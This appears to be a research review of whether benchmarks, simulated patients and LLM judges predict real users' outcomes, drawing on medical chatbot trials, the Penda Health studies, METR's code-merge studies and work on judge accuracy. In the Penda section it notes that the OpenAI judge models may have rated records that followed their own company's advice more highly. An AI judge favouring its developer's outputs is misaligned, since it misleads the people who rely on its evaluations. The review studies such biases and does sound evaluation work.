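The first was MedQA, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, from 6 on tinnitus to 40 each on pneumonia and anaemia. They compared each model's score on a topic with the success rate of the people who used that model for the matching scenario. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. The exam score was higher than the participants' success rate at naming conditions in all 30 comparisons, and higher than their success rate at choosing a service in 26.

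Across topics, MedQA scores were also largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

The exam scores accurately measured whether a model could answer a medical question after an examiner had selected the relevant facts and listed the possible answers. But participants had to select the facts themselves, and they had no list of answers for the second question.

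In the second test, GPT-4o simulated the patients. It received a scenario and the same two questions as the participants, then consulted one of the three chatbots. Ten runs of each scenario with each chatbot produced 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than people did, and chose the right service 57.3% of the time, somewhat more often than people did.

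Bean and colleagues also checked whether people succeeded more often in the scenarios where simulated patients did. For each chatbot, they fitted a straight line relating human success to simulated success. A slope of 1 would mean that human success rises by one percentage point for each point that simulated success rises, while a slope of 0 would mean that simulated success doesn't help predict human success.

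| Slope, with margin of error | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a service | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |
| Naming a condition | −0.01 ± 0.34 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The low slopes for choosing a service are weaker evidence against the simulation than they seem. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, the simulated patients chose correctly either every time or never. If real people succeeded 30% of the time where the simulated patients always failed, and 60% of the time where the simulated patients always succeeded, the slope would be only 0.3, even though the simulation would have separated hard scenarios from easy ones perfectly. Each slope is also estimated from just ten scenarios, so the margins of error are wide. The simulation may have been somewhat useful for predicting the choice of service, but there is no sign that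 it could predict which conditions people would name.

This failure is more troubling than that of MedQA because a simulated patient, unlike an exam, is meant to imitate a real patient in conversation. GPT-4o was prompted to act as someone without medical knowledge, use everyday language and keep its messages reasonably short. But real participants also left out important symptoms and overlooked good advice. Simulated customers likewise tend to be more forthcoming and cooperative than real ones.

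The trial has two important limits. First, the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all three that they tested. A newer chatbot might ask better questions or present its advice more clearly. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether their users will benefit. Second, the participants were healthy people reading symptoms from a sheet. Someone who has gallstones can feel where it hurts and has a stronger reason to get the answer right.

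### Better decisions at Penda Health

An AI system might help more if its user has medical training and the relevant facts are already on the screen. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built such a system, AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check a patient's electronic record during the visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow mark with advice that the clinician may ignore, or a red mark with a warning that the clinician must acknowledge. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship.

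*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. After an initial period when Penda was still improving the tool, clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

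The researchers also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the records with the same instructions. The models agreed with a physician about as well as two physicians agreed with each other on whether the clinician had made an error in taking the patient's history, but the physicians agreed only modestly. Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa) was 0.26 between two physicians, 0.28 between GPT-4.1 and a physician, and 0.31 between o3 and a physician. The table shows how much the tool appeared to reduce errors according to each rater.

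| Reduction in errors | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Tests ordered | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

The models' ratings showed a larger benefit in history-taking and treatment than the physicians' ratings did. The models' ratings may have been more accurate, because random mistakes in the physicians' ratings would make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it was. But the models came from the same company as the model giving the advice, and they may have rated records that followed such advice more highly. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, which could have influenced the ratings. The study can't separate these explanations.

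Patients reported little difference. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had used the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That gap could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients responded.

### Did the patients do better?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda designed to answer this question. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The tool still ran on GPT-4o (Michigan Public, 2026), a model from 2024.

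Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and again preferred the work of clinicians who had used the tool. The odds that they considered a diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high for these clinicians. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this estimate was uncertain, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The median patient satisfaction score was 4 in both groups.

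These results don't show that the experts were wrong about the quality of care. If the tool reduced treatment failures by 16%, as it did diagnostic errors in the earlier study, about 17 patients in 1,000 would have a treatment failure instead of 20. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and 1 more, so their trial is compatible with a benefit of this size and also with none. Most patients in primary care get better with or without the tool, which makes an improvement hard to detect. The researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to find a modest effect on rarer events, such as hospitalisation or death.

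Clinicians also did not always act on the advice and, as in the Oxford trial, good advice did not guarantee a good decision. In 1,000 cases with a red warning, experts rated about 92% of the tool's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's decision on whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

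In the earlier Penda study, Korom and colleagues saw how much this depended on the people using the tool. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a serious warning unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the warnings. Penda then made the tool more reliable, coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. That share fell to 20% among clinicians with access and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the initial period to 13% afterwards. GPT-4o was the underlying model throughout, so its score on a medical benchmark could not have predicted this change.

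Patients' behaviour can be a misleading measure of success too. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medication later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. They suggest that patients were happier when they got the medicine they wanted, whether or not they needed it. A developer who treated fewer visits to other providers as a sign of good care would have scored the inappropriate prescriptions higher.

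### Code that passes the tests

Researchers can get an answer faster in software than in medicine, because they don't have to wait for a patient to recover. A contributor to an open-source project submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's code, and the maintainers review it and decide whether to merge it into the main version. Coding benchmarks usually use unit tests instead of this review.

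METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compares the two kinds of assessment in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave 18 real tasks from two large projects to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. One was to write a function that extracts part of a text without cutting an emoji in half. The agent passed the human author's tests, which it could not see, in 38% of attempts.

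METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's submissions and found none that a project could have merged without further work. Eleven had failed the tests. Of the four that had passed, one had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had problems such as incorrect formatting. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four ready to merge, about a third of the time the average task had originally taken, so the agent's work still had some value.

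Both projects have strict standards, and METR's researchers did not maintain either one. In a larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three other projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of these pull requests had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code.

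Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough. METR therefore also gave them 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted in the past, and they approved only 68% of these. METR used this figure to adjust the results for AI:

adjusted merge rate = share of the model's attempts that maintainers would merge / 0.68

If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted merge rate is 50%. On average, the models' test scores were about 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted merge rates and 35 points higher than their unadjusted rates. Even after the adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Across projects, the gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

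The maintainers' reasons show whether the tests were wrong or only checked less than the maintainers did. Some changes solved the problem, but their code was too long or ignored the project's conventions. The tests were right about these changes, because they only checked whether the code worked. Other changes did not fix the problem or broke another part of the project, and the tests missed these faults. GPT-5 did considerably worse than the recent Claude models on code quality, a difference that a test score would not show.

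Some features of the study may make the gap look too large. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. In a small check, maintainers accepted such a change for 1 of 27 issues, but OpenAI's audit found enough faulty tests in this benchmark that the true share could be higher. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human-written changes and approved them more readily, which would make the AI's work look worse by comparison. However, METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI.

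The agents also had only one attempt, while a human contributor can revise a change after maintainers object. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Many of the rejected changes might have passed with better instructions or a round of feedback. Still, the results show that a benchmark score of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of an agent's work is ready to use.

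Even a maintainer's approval doesn't show whether AI saves developers time. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they used AI. At the time, leading models could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The time needed to check and repair code that is nearly right may explain part of that result, though neither comparison of tests with human review was designed to establish this. The finding is also old for this field, and a new trial would be harder to interpret. METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task is no longer a simple measure of productivity.

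### An earlier example from search engines

Researchers who study search engines faced the same problem more than 20 years ago. They often test a search system on a fixed collection of documents and queries. People decide in advance which documents are relevant to each query, and a program can then score any system by how high it ranks those documents. This lets researchers compare many systems without recruiting new users each time.

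Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000), in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, tested whether search systems with better automated scores gave people better results. They chose the ranking method that had improved the score most over a basic system, then asked people to use the two systems to find as many different examples of something as they could. The higher-scoring method gave people no reliable advantage.

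In *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*, Turpin and Hersh (2001) looked for the reason. The better system had also ranked relevant documents higher for the queries that people typed themselves, so the score had measured ranking quality correctly. Most likely, people using the weaker system looked further down the list and found what they needed there. The system's score was a poor guide to people's results in the Oxford trial too, but there the reason was that people failed to use much of what a good system offered.

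Later studies found that the strength of the link depends on the task. In *User Performance versus Precision Measures for Simple Search Tasks*, Turpin and Scholer (2006) gave people search results of deliberately varied quality. Better rankings did not significantly reduce the time people took to find one relevant document and were only weakly related to how many relevant documents people found in five minutes.

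Smucker and Jethani (2010), however, found a strong link in *Human Performance and Retrieval Precision Revisited*, which used tightly controlled tasks and an interface that limited what people could do. People had fewer ways to work around a poor ranking, so they depended more on its quality. An automated score may therefore predict results better for a product that limits what users can do, such as one that shows a single answer, than for one that they can question, correct or ignore.

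## Why does accuracy fall when the target is a person's experience?

Researchers have asked judges two kinds of question about privacy, and judges do much better on one than the other. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), a judge and a human reviewer each decided whether an AI assistant had leaked a secret, counting a leak only if the core details were revealed completely and explicitly. They agreed on 93 of 100 conversations. In the other seven, the judge flagged a partial disclosure or strong hint that the reviewer did not. *MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark for assistants in group conversations, reports kappas between 0.87 and 0.92 for a similar comparison.

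Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, asked people how a reply seemed to them, for example whether it respected their privacy preferences. On these questions, the LLM judges' ratings had rank correlations of only 0.24 to 0.68 with people's average ratings. The studies also differ in their scenarios and models, but the largest difference is in what the judge had to predict.

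### People disagree about the same reply

Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 write one reply for each of 90 everyday situations, such as answering an email when the thread contains private details. They recruited 94 people in the United States, who each rated the replies for five situations, and every reply had at least five raters. The questions covered whether the reply completed the task, how helpful it was, whether the person would use it and how well it protected privacy. Five judge models answered the same questions five times per situation.

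People rated the replies helpful 87% of the time, but their agreement on individual replies was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36. In 30% of the situations, at least two people chose opposite ends of the scale on whether the reply respected privacy norms. Alpha tends to be low when most ratings are favourable, but people's written explanations show that they also wanted different things. Two raters accepted a reply that put a temporary password in an email, while the others thought that nobody should email a password. Another reply gave children's names to a childcare network, and three raters objected while two considered the names relevant to the request.

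The five judges agreed with one another much more closely (alpha 0.78). Such agreement isn't a bad sign in itself. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four judges reached 0.87 when scoring answers to questions about images, and people found the main judge's verdicts appropriate. But when users disagree, a judge that gives one answer per reply has to be wrong about some of them.

Suppose ten users rate each of four replies, and a judge with no information about the individual users labels each reply "satisfied" or "dissatisfied".

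| Reply | Satisfied users | Dissatisfied users | Best single answer | Users it is right about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | Satisfied | 9 |
| B | 7 | 3 | Satisfied | 7 |
| C | 6 | 4 | Satisfied | 6 |
| D | 2 | 8 | Dissatisfied | 8 |
| All | 24 | 16 | | 30 |

Such a judge can be right about at most 30 of the 40 ratings, or 75%. That is higher than the 61% rate at which two randomly chosen users agree about a reply, but even the best judge identifies only 8 of the 16 dissatisfied users. It also looks too lenient, because it predicts satisfaction in 30 cases when only 24 users were satisfied.

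The limit applies to predictions about individuals. A judge that estimated the share of users satisfied with each reply could still get the average exactly right. Wu and colleagues recommend that judges capture the range of users' opinions instead of giving a single score. Asking several models doesn't produce that range. On personal privacy preferences, Qwen-3 chose "agree" for every situation, while the other four models' answers ranged from "strongly disagree" to "agree". The judges' answers therefore had the same spread for every reply, whether or not people disagreed about it.

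*LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes, 2025) reports a larger survey that supports the distinction between the average and the individual. In the survey, 677 people from 45 countries rated how private texts were, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). There were 250 texts, including emails, medical questions and product reviews, and about 55 people rated each one. Thirteen models rated the same texts. Alpha among the people was 0.39, close to the figure for Wu's participants. Many of the models, especially the larger ones, agreed strongly with the average human rating. They agreed much less with individuals, about as well as two individuals agreed with each other.

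These models did better on average ratings than Wu's judges did, but they had an easier task. The researchers chose many of the texts so that some would be easy to link to their author and others hard, and they gave both people and models a definition of each point on the scale. Wu's participants applied their own standards, and most of the replies they rated were good, which left less variation to predict.

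If differences between users explain much of the error, giving the same judge model information about the user should reduce it. Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on the planning conversations in which 90 people had rated every reply. They gave the model a summary of each person's earlier ratings on other kinds of task, which described what separated a 3 from a 4, and a 4 from a 5, for that person. The correlation between the model's ratings and the person's new ratings was 0.36, compared with at most 0.21 for judges without such information.

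Some of this gain comes from knowing how generously a person rates, since copying their earlier scores reached 0.33. But copying was poor at detecting dissatisfaction, with an F1 of 0.24 compared with 0.37 for the judge with the summary. The summary therefore seems to contain information about what the person wants, not just how they use the scale.

Differences between users can't explain errors on replies that nearly all users judge the same way. In one of Wu's situations, all five participants considered credit card details sensitive, but Mistral, the model acting as judge, detected no explicitly sensitive information such as financial data.

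### The judge and the user see different things

A user knows why they asked, how much time they have and what is on their screen, but a judge has this information only if the developer supplies it. The judge may also have evidence that the user lacks, such as the retrieved answers that Trendyol's judges used to detect invented details in a reply.

*AgenticShop* (2026) shows that a judge agrees less with people when it has less evidence. The benchmark tests AI agents that choose products for online shoppers, and its judge normally sees a screenshot of the product page and information extracted from it. The judge's agreement with two human evaluators fell significantly without the extracted information, and fell furthest when it had only the page's web address. A web address is too little evidence for a good judgement, and a judge that has to infer a user's satisfaction from a final "ok" has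 little more.

An outsider's labels can also be accurate but reveal little about users' satisfaction if they measure the wrong thing. Search researchers usually ask whether a document is relevant to a query, but *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document* (2025) has a model estimate how useful the document was to the searcher. Adding these usefulness labels to a program that predicts searchers' satisfaction from their behaviour improved its predictions more than adding relevance labels did, including relevance labels from human annotators.

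A developer can give the judge a record of what the user did, but actions are often ambiguous. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) does this for AI overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. Its prompt tells the judge to interpret each action, mark it as evidence of satisfaction, evidence of dissatisfaction or neutral, and then predict a score from 1 to 5 without simply adding up the marks. That restriction is sensible because someone who leaves the page immediately may have found the answer or given up.

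Missing evidence may explain part of the fall in accuracy, but it can't explain all of it. In UXBench, customer-service experts who read only the transcripts also struggled, and their overall accuracy was about the same as the best judge's. But the judges of the literature-report tool had the same material as the researchers who used it, and still predicted the researchers' reactions no better than a judge that always answered "liked".

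### Judges reward a particular style

Judges also make mistakes when everything relevant is in the text. *Style over Substance*, by Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, tested judges including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash on social conversations among several people. Such conversations have no fixed goal, and a good line has to suit both the speaker's character and what the others have just said. Cohen's kappa between judges and people was about 0.11 to 0.17. With two equally common labels, that would mean they agreed in only 56% to 59% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

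Samanta and colleagues then ran controlled tests to find the reason. The judges could detect extreme changes of topic, but they preferred lines written in the style of an AI assistant to natural dialogue. The researchers conclude that the judges were classifying style instead of assessing whether a line fitted the conversation.

Two other studies also find that judges have trouble with dialogue. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* uses conversations by professional scriptwriters, with more than 36,000 human annotations of individual turns. Judges working without a reference were unreliable compared with the experts. The conversations were scripted, so the judges' errors did not come from missing a real user's thoughts. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's ratings of a line's intention and style correlated with human ratings at only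 0.34 and 0.35, even after extensive prompt work. That test used only 50 samples, so the true correlations could be quite different.

The wording of the judge's question can also change the verdict. In *DialDefer*, Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues found that models judged a claim differently when asked whether a speaker was correct rather than whether a statement was correct. The claim and the evidence stayed the same, so missing information and differences between users cannot explain this.

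Users care about style too, so a developer shouldn't tell a judge to ignore it. Hong and colleagues trained a judge on user feedback, then compared pairs of replies to the same message where it had approved one and rejected the other. The approved replies tended to open more directly. For example, one opened with a plain admission that the earlier answer was inaccurate, while the rejected reply opened with formulaic thanks for the correction. This comparison relies on the trained judge's verdicts, so it is only indirect evidence of what users prefer, but it suggests that judges may go wrong by rewarding a style that users find stiff.

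Researchers could test this explanation directly by rewriting natural replies in an assistant's style without changing their content, then showing both versions to judges and users. If both groups' ratings changed by the same amount, a bias towards style could not explain the gap between their ratings.

### Judges miss quiet failures

Most of the judges in UXBench and at Trendyol missed dissatisfied users more often than they wrongly flagged satisfied ones. Some of the dissatisfaction they missed is hard to detect. Long-windedness was the most common fault in the UXBench replies that users disliked, but these replies averaged 836 Chinese characters, only 12% more than the 748 for replies that users liked. The disliked replies also followed shorter questions, which averaged 26 characters compared with 39. A reply can be too long for one question and about right for another, so a judge that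 looked for unusually long replies would miss many of these cases.

Some failures are much easier to see. In one of Wu's situations, Emily asked John for job-hunting tips, and GPT-5, writing as John, told her about a friend's upcoming interview. Four of the five participants noticed that this didn't answer her question, but all five judges called the reply helpful in all five runs. Because the users largely agreed and the exchange itself showed the problem, this looks like a plain error of judgement.

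Even so, a tendency to approve isn't always a bias. In the invented example, the best possible judge overestimated satisfaction because it followed the majority on each reply. A judge that assumes most users are satisfied is right about most products, including Trendyol's assistant, but will seem lenient on a test like UXBench, where half the cases are bad. A developer could tell the judge the true proportion of bad cases and see whether it still approved too often. This might correct the average, but it wouldn't necessarily make the judge better at telling satisfied users from dissatisfied ones.

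Judges are also stricter than people on some tasks. The models in Meisenbacher's survey chose "somewhat private" and "very private" more often than people did, while people more often chose the two lowest ratings. The judge in *PrivacyBench* was stricter than its human reviewer, and the judges that rated coding sessions predicted lower scores than users gave. The evidence supports a more general explanation than a tendency to approve, which is that a judge applies its own threshold and can't determine the user's from the transcript.

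### The user's next step is part of the result

A user's rating describes the conversation they had, but developers often want to know how users would have reacted to a different system. Many tests therefore take a stored conversation, replace one reply and have a judge score the new one. Wang and colleagues do this at 300 points in their 90 participants' conversations. The model under test writes only the next reply, and the judge predicts how that participant would rate it. Every model responds to the same users and histories, which makes the comparison fair.

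The user cannot respond to the new reply, though. Suppose a model answers the headache patient in the Oxford trial by asking whether the pain came on suddenly. A judge might give this message a modest score because it contains no diagnosis or advice. But its value depends on whether the patient answers and what the model does with the answer. The next message in the stored conversation can't show this, because the patient wrote it in response to a different reply. Wang and colleagues therefore present their benchmark as a way to screen models before testing them with people.

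Users can also leave the conversation. Hong and colleagues examined 2,000 complaints to the Chinese assistant and found that over 83% of these conversations ended immediately after a poorly written apology. A transcript that ends there doesn't show whether a better apology, or a correct answer without one, would have kept the user in the conversation.

Results from the Nairobi clinics and the Oxford trial suggest that users' behaviour matters separately from the quality of the model. Clinicians left fewer serious warnings unresolved after Penda coached them, although improvements to the tool may explain part of the drop. The Oxford participants often failed to report a relevant condition that had come up in the conversation.

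This explanation would be much weaker if scores on stored conversations ranked systems in the same order as new conversations with people did. The two rankings are most likely to match when users have few choices, as in the search experiment with a restricted interface.

### Could the labels be wrong instead?

Judges might be more accurate than they appear if feedback is a poor record of what users felt. People press the wrong button, rate carelessly or ask a question again for reasons unrelated to the reply. This noise is different from disagreement, where one person likes a reply, another dislikes it, and both labels can be correct.

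Averages over a few people contain some noise, and a standard formula gives a rough idea of how much. If one person's ratings have reliability a, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences between replies, the average of n people's ratings has reliability

n × a / (1 + (n − 1) × a)

If we take Wu's alpha of 0.36 as an estimate of a, the average of five people's ratings has a reliability of about 0.74. Even a judge that gave every reply its true average would correlate with the measured averages at only about √0.74 = 0.86. For Meisenbacher's texts, with 55 raters each, the same calculation gives 0.99, which may be another reason the models in that survey matched the average so well.

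Dividing the correlations in Wu's study by 0.86 raises their range from 0.24–0.68 to about 0.28–0.79. The highest correlation then looks respectable, but the lowest hardly changes. The alpha of 0.36 covers all the questions together, so the ceiling could be lower for some of them.

A similar calculation is possible for the thumbs-down ratings at Trendyol. The judge o4-mini flagged about 42% of the shoppers who gave a thumbs-down and 18% of those who gave a thumbs-up. Suppose that it actually caught every dissatisfied shopper, and that a share s of the thumbs-downs came from satisfied shoppers, whom it flagged at the usual 18%. Then

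0.42 = (1 − s) + 0.18 × s

and s is about 0.71. Seven in ten thumbs-downs would have to be mistakes, which is hard to believe of a button that people press deliberately.

UXBench's labels are more open to doubt because many of its signals are indirect. If 41% of the bad labels were wrong, GPT-5.2 could have caught every user who was actually dissatisfied. That share seems too high, since models and experts had checked the cases, but a smaller share of wrong labels would still make the judges look more lenient than they are. Wrong labels also can't explain why some judges caught five times as many bad cases as others, since all the judges were scored against the same labels.

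Researchers could measure the noise in users' ratings by asking the same people to rate the same replies again a few weeks later. If people often contradicted their first ratings, the judges' measured accuracy would understate how well they perform. The differences between users would be real if people mostly repeated their ratings.

### What a stronger model could fix

A stronger model can use the available evidence better, but it can't recover information that the evidence doesn't contain. The table applies this distinction to the five explanations.

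| Source of error | Would a stronger judge model help? | What else could help? |
|---|---|---|
| Users disagree about the same reply | Not beyond the limit for one answer per reply | The user's past ratings, or an estimate of the share of users who would be satisfied |
| The judge lacks something the user saw or wanted | A little, by making better guesses | The user's goal, screen and behaviour |
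| The judge rewards an assistant's style | Probably, though GPT-5.2 still had the problem | Examples of what real users preferred |
| The judge is too lenient or too harsh | Partly | A correction based on a sample of human ratings |
| The result depends on what the user does next | Not for a stored conversation | New conversations with users |

In Wang and colleagues' results for 20 of their participants, information about the user seemed to help more than a stronger model, though the comparison is rough. On weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large errors more heavily than small ones, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 without information about the user and 0.28 with the summary of past ratings. Adjusting its scores to match how each person usually used the scale raised this to 0.34, and then replacing Qwen3-8B with the stronger GPT-5.4 mini raised it to 0.42. The researchers did not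 report how GPT-5.4 mini did without information about the user. A stronger model could make a larger difference in that case, and newer models did catch many more of the bad cases in UXBench.

The best of these judges had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's ratings, so its scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in those ratings. A longer record of each person's ratings might help, but the kind of information also matters. *PrivacySIM* (2026) had models simulate people's privacy decisions from facts about them, and found that people's stated attitudes to privacy were not always the best predictor of what they did. A judge may therefore be less accurate when given a person's answers to an attitude survey than when given a record of their past choices.

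Some corrections need only general information about how people judge. *MELISSA* compared a judge's scores with expert ratings of 100 technical interviews conducted by an AI system. Correcting the judge's systematic biases cut its error by more than half, without retraining. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) gave judges examples of how people had labelled another reply to the same privacy problem, and every pair of judges then agreed more closely. This may only mean that the judges now applied the same standard, which is useful if most users share it.

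*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges changed their criteria between pairs of answers to the same question. Their verdicts became considerably more consistent when they wrote one rubric per question and reused it. But in UXBench, judges with rubrics identified fewer of the dissatisfied users than judges without rubrics. A fixed rubric can make a judge more consistent, but it improves agreement with users only if it covers what those users care about.

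## Can evaluators be trained to predict what users will like?

If a judge applies its own standards instead of the users', a developer can try to change those standards, most easily by rewriting the prompt. Hong and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt on five of the models they had tested on UXBench. One told the judge to reason step by step, and another gave it worked examples. The third told it to infer the user's profile first: their knowledge of the subject, what they wanted, their mood and the style of answer they expected.

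Only the profile prompt helped consistently, raising accuracy by an average of 4.54 percentage points. It improved four models and left the fifth no worse. Step-by-step reasoning and examples gave limited and inconsistent gains. The researchers label their chart as accuracy on negative feedback, so some of the gain may come from judges becoming harsher towards every reply.

Examples helped the small model Qwen3-8B more in the study by Wang and colleagues. Its F1 for finding replies that users had rated unsatisfactory rose from 0.17 to 0.27, though its correlation with the ratings stayed at about 0.19. Training a judge on thousands of users' reactions might improve its predictions more than rewording its prompt.

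### Training a judge on feedback

Hong and colleagues trained a version of Tencent's Hunyuan-3 as a reward model, which learns from human feedback to score outputs. They trained it on 17,106 replies from the same Chinese assistant, using the users' explicit feedback as the correct answers. About half of the feedback was positive. The training conversations took place in May 2026 and the test conversations between January and March, so no test case could appear in the training data.

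The table compares it with four untrained models, including one from the Hunyuan family. The last column is a calculation from the published figures.

| Judge | All cases correct | Good cases correct | Bad cases correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% | 1.42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.2% | 92.7% | 55.7% | 1.60 |
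| Hunyuan 3 Preview | 64.3% | 95.6% | 33.1% | 1.27 |

Overall, the trained judge beat Claude Opus 4.7 by only 1.9 percentage points, or 38 cases out of 2,000, which could be chance. The difference was much larger on the 1,000 bad cases, where the trained judge caught 724 and Claude caught 615. But the trained judge also wrongly flagged 179 good cases, compared with Claude's 109, so it caught more of the bad cases partly because it flagged more replies overall.

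Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a judge's ability to tell cases apart from its readiness to flag them. It assumes that every reply arouses some degree of suspicion in the judge, which flags the reply if the suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width among good and bad cases, the distance between the two curves is

d′ = z(share of good cases correct) + z(share of bad cases correct)

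where z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A judge that can't tell the cases apart has a d′ of 0, however strict or lenient it is.

Measured by d′, the trained judge was about as good as Claude Opus 4.7 at telling satisfied users from dissatisfied ones, and GPT-5.5 was slightly better than both. The trained judge's d′ was 1.51, up from 1.27 for Hunyuan 3 Preview. But with an ideal threshold, a judge with a d′ of 1.27 would get about 74% of these cases right, compared with Hunyuan 3 Preview's actual 64%. Most of the trained judge's 13-point gain therefore seems to come from correcting Hunyuan 3 Preview's leniency, and the rest from better discrimination.

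This calculation assumes a bell curve, and one pair of figures per judge is not enough to check that assumption. If the calculation is roughly right, a developer might get much of the benefit without training, by asking a strong model for the probability that the user was dissatisfied and using a few hundred labelled conversations to choose a cut-off. Hong and colleagues did not test this approach.

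The right threshold also depends on how many users are dissatisfied. Half the feedback in the trained judge's training data was negative, as in UXBench. At Trendyol, 77% of the shoppers who gave ratings were satisfied. With the same error rates there, the judge would be right about 80% of the time, compared with 83% for Claude Opus 4.7, and about 45% of the replies it flagged would be false alarms. It would still find more of the dissatisfied shoppers than Claude Opus 4.7, so a team with time to read the flagged conversations might prefer it.

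The trained judge also had an advantage because the researchers tested it on the same product it had learned from. That is a fair test for a company that wants to monitor its own assistant, but it leaves open whether a judge trained on one company's users would work for another's.

### Grading 26 models

The researchers then used the trained judge to compare AI assistants. They collected 4,900 user messages whose original replies had drawn negative feedback, and asked 26 models to write new replies. The judge scored each new reply from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as good. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 57.1% good replies. Claude Opus 4.7 had 44.5%, GPT-5.2 had 30.8% and GPT-5 mini came last with 24.0%.

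Another test used 500 conversations in which the user had just complained. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got only 12.8% of its replies approved. Nearly half of the models' replies relied mainly on an apology, while fewer than 4% went straight to a correction.

These percentages can't be read as the share of users who would be satisfied. On the original judging task, the trained judge approved 27.6% of the bad cases. If that rate held here, even a model that satisfied nobody would score 27.6%. GPT-5 mini scored lower than that on the first test, and all 26 models scored far lower on the complaints, so the judge must have been harsher on these conversations than on the ones the researchers used to measure its accuracy.

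One possible reason is that the judge reads the whole conversation. A conversation that already contains a complaint may look likely to end badly whatever the next reply is. The good and bad cases in the judging task also came from different conversations, and the bad ones had shorter questions on average. Some of the judge's accuracy could therefore come from recognising the kinds of question that tend to disappoint people. This would help it predict feedback but not rank 26 models that all answer the same questions. Researchers could measure the effect by hiding the reply and having the judge predict the feedback from the question and the earlier conversation.

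### Would an ordinary judge have done?

Hong and colleagues also had three untrained models grade the replies. The share of replies that each judge approved varied enormously.

| Model that wrote the replies | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.3% | 71.0% | 33.5% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.5% | 84.5% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
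| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.3% | 95.9% | 41.5% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.8% | 82.3% | 44.3% | 44.5% |
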